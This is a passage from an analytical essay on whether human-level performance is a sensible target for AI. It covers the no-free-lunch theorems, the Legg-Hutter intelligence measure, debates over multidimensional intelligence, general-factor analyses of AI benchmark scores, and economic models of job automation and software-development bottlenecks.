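Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. An old home computer would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, but somebody has to write its programs. Being able to run any program does not mean being able to work out which program solves a problem. The comparison with Turing machines therefore does not establish Hassabis's claim that people can learn anything computable.

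A more useful standard would be how wide a range of real problems a being can learn to solve with realistic time and effort. By this standard, people are far more general than any other animal. Hassabis stresses that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent science and the Boeing 747. He also draws the opposite lesson from LeCun's example of chess, because he is impressed that people invented the game at all. Chess is weaker evidence than science or aircraft, though, because people choose games that suit them. A game that nobody could follow would never have become popular, so nobody would count it among the things people are bad at.

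### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out truly general intelligence. These are mathematical results about learning and search. In their best-known form, they prove that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

For example, a learner faces five face-down cards, each either red or black. It turns over three, finds that all are red, and has to guess the other two. They could be red-red, red-black, black-red or black-black, and each combination counts equally. If the learner guesses red-red, it gets two cards right in one case, one right in two cases, and none right in the last, for an average of one. Any other guess, including black-black, has the same average, so seeing three red cards doesn't help the learner guess the other two.

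David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, describes one consequence in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020). Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on data they have held back and keeping the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst method would work just as well. Choosing the best one makes sense in practice because the problems scientists face are not a uniform sample of all possible problems.

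Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain what is different about them. The difference lies in Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length K in Legg and Hutter's formula. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. Almost all random strings of ones and zeros have nearly the highest complexity possible for their length. In symbols, if x is a random string of n bits, then

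P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1 − k)

where K(x) is the complexity of x and k is the number of bits saved. The chance that some program shortens a random string by at least 20 bits is therefore at most one in 524,288. Data from the real world usually compress well, because they contain patterns, and a learner that prefers simple patterns can exploit them.

The same patterns help across subjects that seem to have little in common. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and which links people click, and rearranged each row into an image. They then trained small neural networks designed for pictures on these images. The tables had none of the spatial structure that such networks are built to use, yet the networks predicted the right categories well. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to a bias towards simple solutions. They also found that GPT-3, an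 early large language model, gave exponentially higher probability to simpler sequences of numbers. Even untrained language models gave higher probability to simple sequences.

This weakens the inference that human intelligence is specialised because it evolved for particular problems. A network designed for pictures can learn about airline delays, so a brain that evolved for foraging might also learn calculus, if the problems share enough structure. The experiments used small networks on fairly simple tasks and do not show how far this applies to people.

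In optimisation, the search for the best of many options, the exact condition under which all methods tie is known. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that every problem in the set must be equally likely, and the set must contain every reshuffling of each problem. Someone looking for the highest point in a landscape can usually make progress by walking uphill, because neighbouring points have similar heights. Walking uphill would be useless if the heights were shuffled at random. All methods tie only if these shuffled landscapes are as likely as the real ones, and Igel and Toussaint say that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

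Wolpert warns, however, that a method is not necessarily good at real problems just because those problems are not uniformly distributed. A method does well only if it is aligned with the problems it meets, so anyone who claims that a method is good in general must assume something about those problems. Human intelligence likewise works because its assumptions fit much of the world. The theorem does not show whether that fit is narrow or broad.

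Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument, which does not depend on the theorem, is that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned from scratch, but someone who can read does not need a new skill for every book. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with a shared structure can help each other, though tasks can also compete for a model's capacity and make it worse at both. How much a system loses by being general therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

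### Measuring intelligence across all environments

If some problems should count more than others, we need a rule for weighting them. Legg and Hutter's measure Υ weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments count for more. An agent's performance in an environment is its expected total reward there, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The term "universal intelligence" in the argument between LeCun and Hassabis comes from this measure.

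Legg and Hutter designed the measure so that it would not depend on humans, whom the formula treats as only one possible kind of agent. In *Universal Intelligence* they note that an IQ score only places someone relative to a group of people, which makes little sense for machines that may differ in performance by many orders of magnitude. They use rewards, as psychologists use food in animal experiments, because the test-taker may not understand instructions.

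Researchers can only approximate Υ because no program can calculate K for every input. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that short program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it prints would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, researchers can find a short program that produces a string, but they cannot in general prove that no shorter one exists.

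The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem for anyone who wants an objective scale. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs the program. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that changing the machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed constant. The constant hardly matters when comparing very long strings, but complexity is in the exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

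Suppose chess takes 10 bits to describe in one language and finding one's way through a forest takes 30, while in another language the lengths are reversed. One agent plays perfect chess but always gets lost, and another never gets lost but cannot play chess. If only these two environments counted, the chess player would score about a million times higher than the pathfinder in the first language and about a million times lower in the second, even though the agents are the same.

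Leike and Hutter later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", because it depends on the choice of weighting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore treats the weighting as an explicit part of the measure. The agent with the highest possible score is then the one that does best on average under the chosen weighting. An agent that scores highly under one weighting may not do so under another, just as Wolpert's methods do well only on the problems that suit them.

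Another problem, raised in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), is that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Running a hospital presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe in any ordinary programming language, so skill at it would add almost nothing to a person's score. People would score much better if the reference machine were chosen to have short programs for hospitals, conversations and kitchens, but someone would have to decide that those are the environments that matter.

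## If intelligence has many dimensions, can an AI be smarter than a human?

In his 2017 essay in The Technium, Kevin Kelly rejects the ladder of species and argues that, because intelligence has many dimensions, it means nothing to call a machine smarter than a human. He compares a mind to a symphony, which has pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness, and says people treat intelligence as if it were loudness alone. Calculators are already far better than we are at arithmetic, and Google's memory is beyond ours, but nobody calls Google a superhuman AI, because people do so many other things better. Kelly says we will want to call a machine smarter when it solves problems we could not, though it will really be different.

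Plenty of things with many dimensions are easy to compare, so Kelly may be wrong that nobody can compare minds, even if he is right that intelligence has many dimensions.

### Better at everything

The computer scientist Edward Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten argues that playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than he is at all of them and so is clearly the better player. One ability profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every skill and better on at least one, so the professional's profile dominates Felten's.

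If one player dominates the other, leading on every skill, then that player has the higher weighted average for any positive weights. If each player leads on some skills, changing the weights can reverse the order, as in the earlier example of the machine that was better at arithmetic and the person who was better at making sense of a cluttered room.

The 2017 parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* applies arguments like Kelly's to size, claiming to prove that machines can never become larger than people. One of its mock arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, since a machine might be taller than a person but lighter. But a cargo ship is plainly bigger than a person, even though size has several dimensions.

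The parody refutes the step from "many dimensions" to "no comparison", but it doesn't show that intelligence resembles size. Size has only a few dimensions, and they tend to increase together, since a longer, wider and taller object usually weighs more. Even with size, some comparisons have no answer until someone picks a measure. A flagpole is taller than a person but much thinner, so asking which is bigger overall is not very useful. Kelly could say that comparing an AI with a person is more like comparing a flagpole with a person than comparing a ship with a person.

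Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on Felten's post, is that we may not understand intelligence as well as centre fielding, whose component skills we roughly know and can measure. This matters because whether one profile dominates another depends on which skills are listed. A machine that beats people on ten skills may lose on an eleventh, and leading on every skill gets harder as the list grows. Intelligence has no equivalent of baseball's rules to limit which skills count.

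### How rare is dominance?

Suppose that two beings have random profiles, that their skills are independent of each other and that there are no ties. On any one skill, each being has a 1 in 2 chance of being ahead. The chance that a particular one of them is ahead on all n skills is therefore

P = 1/2^n

which for ten skills is 1 in 1,024. With only this much to go on, Felten's example looks like a very special case.

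Skills often correlate, however, and this makes dominance much more common. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5, the chance becomes

P = 1/(n + 1)

or 1 in 11 for ten skills. At this correlation, one being's lead on each skill behaves like a separate random number minus a random number that all the skills share. All the leads are positive only if the shared number is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance for ten skills rises to nearly 1 in 4.

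Engineers can also find the skills on which an AI system is weak and work on them, so deliberate effort might produce dominance that would arise in nature only by chance.

Kelly predicts that no single AI will do everything better than humans do, because every design involves trade-offs. He thinks a mind built to do everything can't do each thing as well as a mind built for that thing alone. He points out that machines as a class have surpassed people at running, lifting and cutting, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical activity.

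The trade-offs are real, but they don't support the prediction. A decathlete loses to specialists in nearly all ten events but still beats almost everyone else in all of them. Similarly, an AI could dominate people without being the best possible system at anything, because it would only have to do better than people, who face trade-offs too. A general system can also call on specialised ones, for example by passing a chess position to a chess program. Kelly's point about physical machines is better evidence for the prediction, because it shows that dominance can take a very long time even when machines beat people at many separate tasks.

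### Scoring an uneven profile

Most comparisons between people and current AI systems do not involve dominance in either direction. Consider an imaginary machine that performs at 100 times the human level at arithmetic, 1.2 times at writing, 0.6 times at planning and 0.2 times at making sense of a cluttered room. A person scores 1 on all four. Whether the machine is smarter overall depends on how we combine the scores:

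| Way of combining the scores | Machine's result | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25.5 | Machine |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 1.95 | Machine |
| Geometric mean, 10% for arithmetic and 30% for each other skill | 0.89 | Person |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | Person |

The plain average lets one enormous score outweigh everything else, and the winner can depend on whose performance we call 1. If we set the machine's level at 1 on every skill, the person scores 0.01, 0.83, 1.67 and 5. These average about 1.88, so the person is now ahead, although neither's abilities have changed.

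The geometric mean avoids this problem. With equal weights, we multiply the four scores and take the fourth root:

(100 × 1.2 × 0.6 × 0.2)^(1/4) ≈ 1.95

With unequal weights, we raise each score to the power of its weight before multiplying:

100^0.1 × 1.2^0.3 × 0.6^0.3 × 0.2^0.3 ≈ 0.89

If the other three skills share the remaining weight equally, the machine is ahead whenever arithmetic counts for more than about 12 per cent. We can't tell from the scores whether arithmetic should count for 10 per cent of intelligence or 15. The lowest score is also a sensible measure for some tasks, such as those that fail if any part fails.

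Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a more elaborate formula would not help. It might cover every type of task and include a penalty so that great success at one task cannot hide incompetence at another important one. It might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, but another formula that is about equally plausible would give a very different number.

The weights can come from a purpose. An employer, for instance, might weight skills by the wages that people earn for them. The result would measure usefulness to that employer, and someone with another purpose could weight the same skills differently without making a mistake.

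### Strange intelligence

The machine in the example is a savant system, the philosopher Susan Schneider's term for an AI with this kind of uneven profile. She counts chatbots as savant systems too. She groups savant systems with superintelligence as "hyperintelligence" and contrasts both with "strict AGI", meaning AI that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. To become a strict AGI, a chatbot would have to get better at many things and worse at others. She warns that if we expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent, we might be caught off guard.

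This warning would apply even if intelligence were a single quantity. Every hiker who reaches the top of a mountain passes the three-quarter mark, but hikers can take different paths. Similarly, an AI could match a person's total intelligence with a very different mix of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

The word "savant" comes from savant syndrome, in which someone with a disability has one extraordinary skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many in the autistic community find the label deeply problematic, so they call AI "strange intelligence" instead. The less an intelligence thinks like us, the stranger it is. An octopus's intelligence is stranger than a dog's, and AI's is the strangest people have met so far. The term explicitly compares AI with humans, but only by how similarly they think,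 so it doesn't imply that either is more intelligent.

One silly mistake therefore reveals little about an AI's general ability. If intelligence were a single scale, a mistake that no human would make might show that a system was far below us. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can cause an image classifier to put it in the wrong category. Some critics take such errors as proof that the system doesn't understand what it sees, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes these as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. The same caution applies to successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows broad human-level ability.

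The forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401, although the same model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. One commenter reported that o3, an OpenAI model, got the task right. Another expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. In that case, a single line would be accurate enough for a graph of the overall trend, and AI's abilities would seem strange only for a short time.

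Even if there is no correct way to weight the dimensions of intelligence, some weightings are silly, and many comparisons come out the same under all the sensible ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for example, accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. So "smarter than a human" can be clearly true or clearly false of an AI even when neither the AI nor the human is better on every dimension. In other cases, the question has no answer. How often that happens depends on how strongly skills are correlated.

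### The general factor in AI models

Skills seem to be strongly correlated across AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks, or standard tests. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding.

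This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, treats every benchmark as having a difficulty and every model as having a capability on the same scale. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73 per cent and a model at 130 about 27 per cent. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test. By mid-2026 the index drew on Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks.

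The index's numbers have no meaning on their own, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these intervals depend on modelling assumptions. It says IQ has the same problem, since going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as going from 115 to 130. The index may therefore put models in a sensible order without showing how far apart they are.

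The formula also includes only one capability per model, so it would produce one number for each model even if the models had several unrelated abilities. The formula predicts the actual scores well, which supports a single dimension. But it may not fit every model well, and Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get a low score despite being very capable in their own field.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find out what the index leaves out. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. A second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component were relatively bad at vision and advanced maths but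 good at agentic tasks, in which an AI carries out a series of actions, for example to operate a computer. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

More recent data show an even stronger general component. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, using 96 model configurations (models at particular settings, such as high or low reasoning effort) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The number of tests does not explain this difference, because the average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79, while an average of about 0.35 would be enough for the first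 component of twelve tests to account for 40 per cent.

Other studies differ on how many abilities models have. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models, but Zhu cites earlier work that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60. The count depends partly on the rule researchers use to decide when a factor is large enough to keep.

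A factor too small to keep under one of these rules may still carry useful information. Zhu hid the scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn, and tried to predict them from the other eleven benchmarks. A single index explained 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors predicted better only with simple linear methods. The single index did better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. One number therefore accounts for most of the differences between models on these benchmarks, but probably not all.

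Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component from scores on five benchmarks and correlating what was left. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as a sign that the general factor hides specialised abilities. The average is weak evidence, because when five tests contribute almost equally to the first component, each model's leftover scores add up to nearly zero, and their correlations must average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition maths still correlated positively with PhD-level science, as did school arithmetic problems with writing code, though the sample was only 19 models.

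### Why scores rise together

If we tested children aged five to fifteen on reading and running, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at both. That correlation would not mean that reading and running depend on one ability. AI models have a similar age effect, since newer models usually beat older ones on almost everything.

Zhu adjusted the scores on each benchmark for the models' release dates, which is like comparing children only with others of their own age. In a three-factor solution, this reduced the first factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for his 19 models, and the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A large general factor remained in both cases,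 so release date doesn't seem to explain all of it.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the general factor in people is a real cause of performance, such as the efficiency of the brain, or only a summary of many overlapping causes. Krakauer thinks the same question arises for AI, with extra complications. Companies design each model to improve on earlier ones and know which benchmarks it will face, whereas people are not built to do well on IQ tests. Most models also learn from much the same text on the internet.

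Epoch describes two possible explanations for the correlations. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but companies work on all of them because customers want them all, so the scores still rise together. Epoch sees the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question.

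The answer would affect how soon an AI might dominate people in every skill. In a deep world, a company could raise its model's weakest skills without knowing which they were, but in a contingent world it would have to find each weakness and pay to fix it. A skill that nobody paid to improve could then stay below the human level indefinitely.

### One factor each, but no common scale

Even if one general factor underlies models' abilities and another underlies people's, neither can rank a model against a person, just as *g* cannot rank a mouse against an animal of another species. A general factor leaves out whatever the members of a population have in common, including things that all people do easily and no model does well.

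An extreme example shows this. Three models and three people take the same two tests:

| Test-taker | Science | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 30 |
| Person 1 | 30 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 90 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the three models and also among the three people. One factor therefore accounts for all the variance within each group, so anyone can rank its members. But Model 3 beats every person at science and loses to every person at puzzles, so comparing it with Person 1 again requires choosing how to weight the two tests.

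More data of the same kind would not help, because correlations do not depend on average scores. If every model gained 70 points on the puzzles, the correlation among the models would stay the same, and so would the general factor, but Model 3 would now dominate all three people. Researchers could pool people and models in one analysis, but the first component would then partly reflect the gap between the two groups, and it would change with the choice of tests and the number of test-takers from each group.

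Strong correlations among models make Felten's kind of superiority more likely over time, even without a common scale. If the imaginary machine with scores of 100, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 doubles its performance on all four skills every year, it passes the human level at planning after about nine months and at making sense of a cluttered room after two years and four months. From then on it beats people at all four skills, so the choice of weights no longer affects the order. By that time its arithmetic is 500 times the human level. Felten expects machines to surpass human intelligence gradually, in more and more of its dimensions, with no single date when it happens.

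## Why would replacing human work make human performance the target?

In a 2005 paper, Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which a machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. His measure of progress towards human-level AI was "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer.

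Replacing human work is probably the best version of the practical defence of human level as a target, because it avoids having to decide how to weight a machine's uneven abilities. Employers have already divided work into jobs, and they pay a known wage for each. Suppose an economy has 600 receptionists who earn $30,000 a year, 300 programmers who earn $100,000 and 100 financial examiners who earn $80,000. A machine that can only program can do one of the three kinds of job, which accounts for 30 per cent of positions and 54 per cent of total wages. We can calculate all three figures without deciding how much programming contributes to intelligence.

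People also design jobs around human abilities. A company splits its work into pieces that one person can learn, writes the instructions in ordinary language and buys tools that fit human hands. A machine that takes over such a job unchanged needs many of the abilities the job was designed for, but no others, so a machine that replaces a receptionist doesn't have to play chess.

This standard is demanding because many jobs are physical. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could make coffee in a randomly chosen home, and Foresight Institute treats this as a special case of Nilsson's test. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, follows the same idea as Nilsson's test.

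### What wages leave out

Wages depend on scarcity as well as difficulty. If everyone could program, programmers would earn less, but programming would be no easier for a machine. Cleaning pays badly partly because most adults can do it, and Moravec's paradox suggests that tasks most adults can do may be very hard for a robot. So a wage-weighted score is a poor measure of intelligence, but a much better measure of what employers would save. The practical argument depends only on those savings.

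Another difficulty is that prices change once machines do the work. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) mentions elevator operators, typists and travel agents, most of whose tasks are now done by software and simple machines. If we count only the jobs that people hold today, we leave out the work machines have already taken over. We could instead fix the list of jobs at a certain date, but it would then miss newer work, as a list from 1900 would miss repairing computers.

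Jones and Tonetti avoid this in their model by describing tasks very broadly. "Till the soil" is one task, whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and a plough, or with a GPS-guided tractor. This works well for studying economic growth over decades, but it also means that the fraction of work machines can do depends on how finely we describe the work. The employment test therefore still involves some arbitrary choice.

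The employment test also leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after your own child, even though a nanny is paid to do the same things. It leaves out tasks that no person can do, too, since nobody is employed to do them. Goldfeder and colleagues object to human-centred targets because they exclude these tasks, many of which would be very useful. The test therefore measures how much existing paid work AI could take over, which may be only a small part of what AI is worth.

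### Does the machine have to be as good as the worker?

Nilsson asked for acceptable performance, which may be less than human performance. AI Impacts imagines AI replacing every hairdresser and giving haircuts that are slightly worse but very cheap. The occupation would disappear without AI reaching human level at it. This is a problem for the practical argument, which assumes a machine must perform as well as the people it replaces.

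How much worse the machine can be depends on costs. Suppose a worker does a task for $40. An AI attempt costs $4, and someone checks the result for $10. If the attempt has failed, the worker does the task after all, for the usual $40. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the average cost of using it is

4 + 10 + (1 − p) × 40

This is less than $40 when p is more than 14/40, or 35 per cent. An employer could therefore save money with an AI that fails most of the time, even if the worker almost never fails. The calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure and that the delay costs nothing.

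Checking AI's work can cost more than checking a person's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review when AI had written the code. If the $10 check cost 11.8 per cent more, the AI would have to succeed 38 per cent of the time instead of 35, which is still far below human reliability.

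The threshold is much higher if nobody checks. Suppose an undetected failure costs $1,000, and the worker fails 1 per cent of the time. The worker then costs $40 plus an average of $10 in failures, or $50 per task. The AI costs

4 + (1 − p) × 1,000

which is less than $50 only if p is more than 95.4 per cent. More generally, the AI is cheaper when

p > h − (W − A) / F

where h is the worker's success rate, W is what the worker costs, A is what the AI costs and F is the cost of a failure. If a failure costs $100,000, the AI has to succeed about 98.96 per cent of the time, almost the same as the worker's 99 per cent. So human reliability is roughly the right target when failures are very expensive and hard to catch. The target can even be higher than that. If an AI attempt costs $60 and a failure costs $10,000, the AI has to succeed 99.2 per cent of the time, because it has to make up for being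 more expensive.

Economists usually state the rule in terms of cost per unit of output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm uses a machine for a task when

ψₖ / r ≥ ψₗ / w

Here ψₖ is how much a unit of machinery produces, r is the price of using it, ψₗ is how much a unit of labour produces and w is the wage. A machine that produces half as much per hour as a worker is the better choice if it costs less than half as much per hour. The firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same per unit of output, and at that point the machine may be more or less productive than the worker.

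Human performance is still part of all these calculations, because the worker is the alternative to the machine. If the worker in the first example charged $20 instead of $40, the AI would have to succeed 70 per cent of the time. The practical argument is therefore right that developers need to know how well people do the work and what they charge for it, but its conclusion that the machine has to do equally well does not follow.

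### Human level at what price?

*At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2015) distinguishes AI that reaches human level at any cost from AI that reaches it at human cost. Grace thinks the first could plausibly come years before the second and should arguably be much less exciting economically. People who ask when human-level AI will arrive often imagine that the two will come together.

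The delay between the two events might be short. AI Impacts observed that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, and computing tends to get cheaper. But it noted that an early human-level system might be more expensive and much slower than a person, so it considered the length of the delay hard to predict.

Forecasters still have to choose how much AGI may cost to run. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 survey that set the limit at five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The survey also required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Most employers get by with average professionals, so a cheaper system could take many jobs without being capable enough to meet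 this definition. A system at the cost limit could meet it but would ordinarily be too expensive to replace many workers, unless its better or faster work was worth the extra money.

### Why nine tasks out of ten are not a job

Most jobs combine many tasks. Suppose a job has ten tasks that take an hour each and have to happen one after another. A machine makes nine of them 100 times as fast. Those nine now take 0.09 hours, but the tenth still takes an hour, so the job takes 1.09 hours instead of ten. Output per hour rises by a factor of only about 9.2. Even if the nine tasks took no time at all, it would rise only by a factor of ten. If the machine also made the tenth task 100 times as fast, output per hour would rise by a factor of 100.

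The tenth task is a bottleneck, which limits total output however fast the others are. It need not be difficult or well paid. All ten tasks take the same time and might pay the same wage, so a wage-weighted score would give each 10 per cent. But speeding up the first task alone raises output by 11 per cent, while speeding up the last remaining one raises it almost elevenfold. Wages are a reasonable guide to the value of automating one task while people do everything else, but they can be very misleading about the value of automating the last one.

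Nilsson's measure handles this better if it counts whole jobs. A machine that can do nine of the ten tasks in every job has automated 90 per cent of tasks, but it can't do any job without help. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI has a similar gap, because the remaining 10 per cent of each occupation's tasks could include the bottleneck.

The same example shows the difference between augmentation, where a machine helps a worker do more or better work, and substitution, where it takes the worker's place. Until a machine can do the tenth task, the employer still needs a person, who becomes far more productive. Once a machine can do that task acceptably, even if no faster than the person, the employer can do without the person and raise output by adding machines instead of hiring.

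Quality can be a bottleneck as well as speed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of every task, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. A worker who succeeds at each of ten tasks 99 per cent of the time gets all ten right about 90 per cent of the time. A machine that succeeds at each task 95.4 per cent of the time, which was enough in the earlier example, gets all ten right only 62 per cent of the time.

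Whether that is good enough depends on what a ruined product costs. If the loss is $10,000, and the worker still costs $40 per task and the machine $4, the machine has to succeed about 98.6 per cent of the time on each task to be cheaper. An employer might therefore use a machine for a single step but not for a long chain of unchecked steps.

Jones and Tonetti use a more flexible model of what they call weak links. In a simplified version, total output is

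Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If nine tasks had infinite output, the total would equal the output of the tenth.

With ten equal tasks and σ = 0.5, making nine of them 100 times as productive multiplies output by 9.2, as in the ten-hour job example. With σ = 0.25, it multiplies output by only about 2.2, assuming the tenth task's output doesn't change. How much a bottleneck matters therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists have to estimate from data.

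Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, even as the machines got better at those tasks, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The paper is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses automated each year, so the exact figure deserves little trust.

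If the figure is even roughly right, developers have good reason to pay attention to the work people still do. Making AI even better at what computers already do well may add little. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that computers do extremely fast, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

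### More code, but not much more software

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers have adopted AI widely and leave detailed records of their work. A programmer saves a set of related changes as a "commit", then submits one or more commits in a "pull request" for colleagues to review and add to the project. The team later packages the project as a release that people can use.

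Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, which avoids comparing them with people who were secretly using AI too. They looked at three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that complete a task on their own. The combined effect of adopting all three got smaller at each stage:

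| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the people who still have to review the code and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort needed at the next stage, which means that more AI output is a poor substitute for that effort. Their model has several stages in a row, so the estimate does not apply directly to the ten-task example, but it suggests strong bottlenecks.

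Some of the decline might have other causes, since lines of code and releases are both imperfect measures of how much useful software people make. AI may write longer code for the same feature, which would inflate the 17-fold increase. A team that releases a new version every month might also put more features into each one, so its output could grow without more releases.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at whether people used more software, using data from the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and the software distribution site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, although it changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The additional apps may be of low quality, or people may need time to find them. If people's attention limits how much software they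 use, an AI that programs better than any human would not remove that limit. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, and its results may not apply to other industries.

A study of one software company shows how an employer can respond to a bottleneck. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set the goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limits on AI use, so the researchers regard its results as closer to the best case than to the average.

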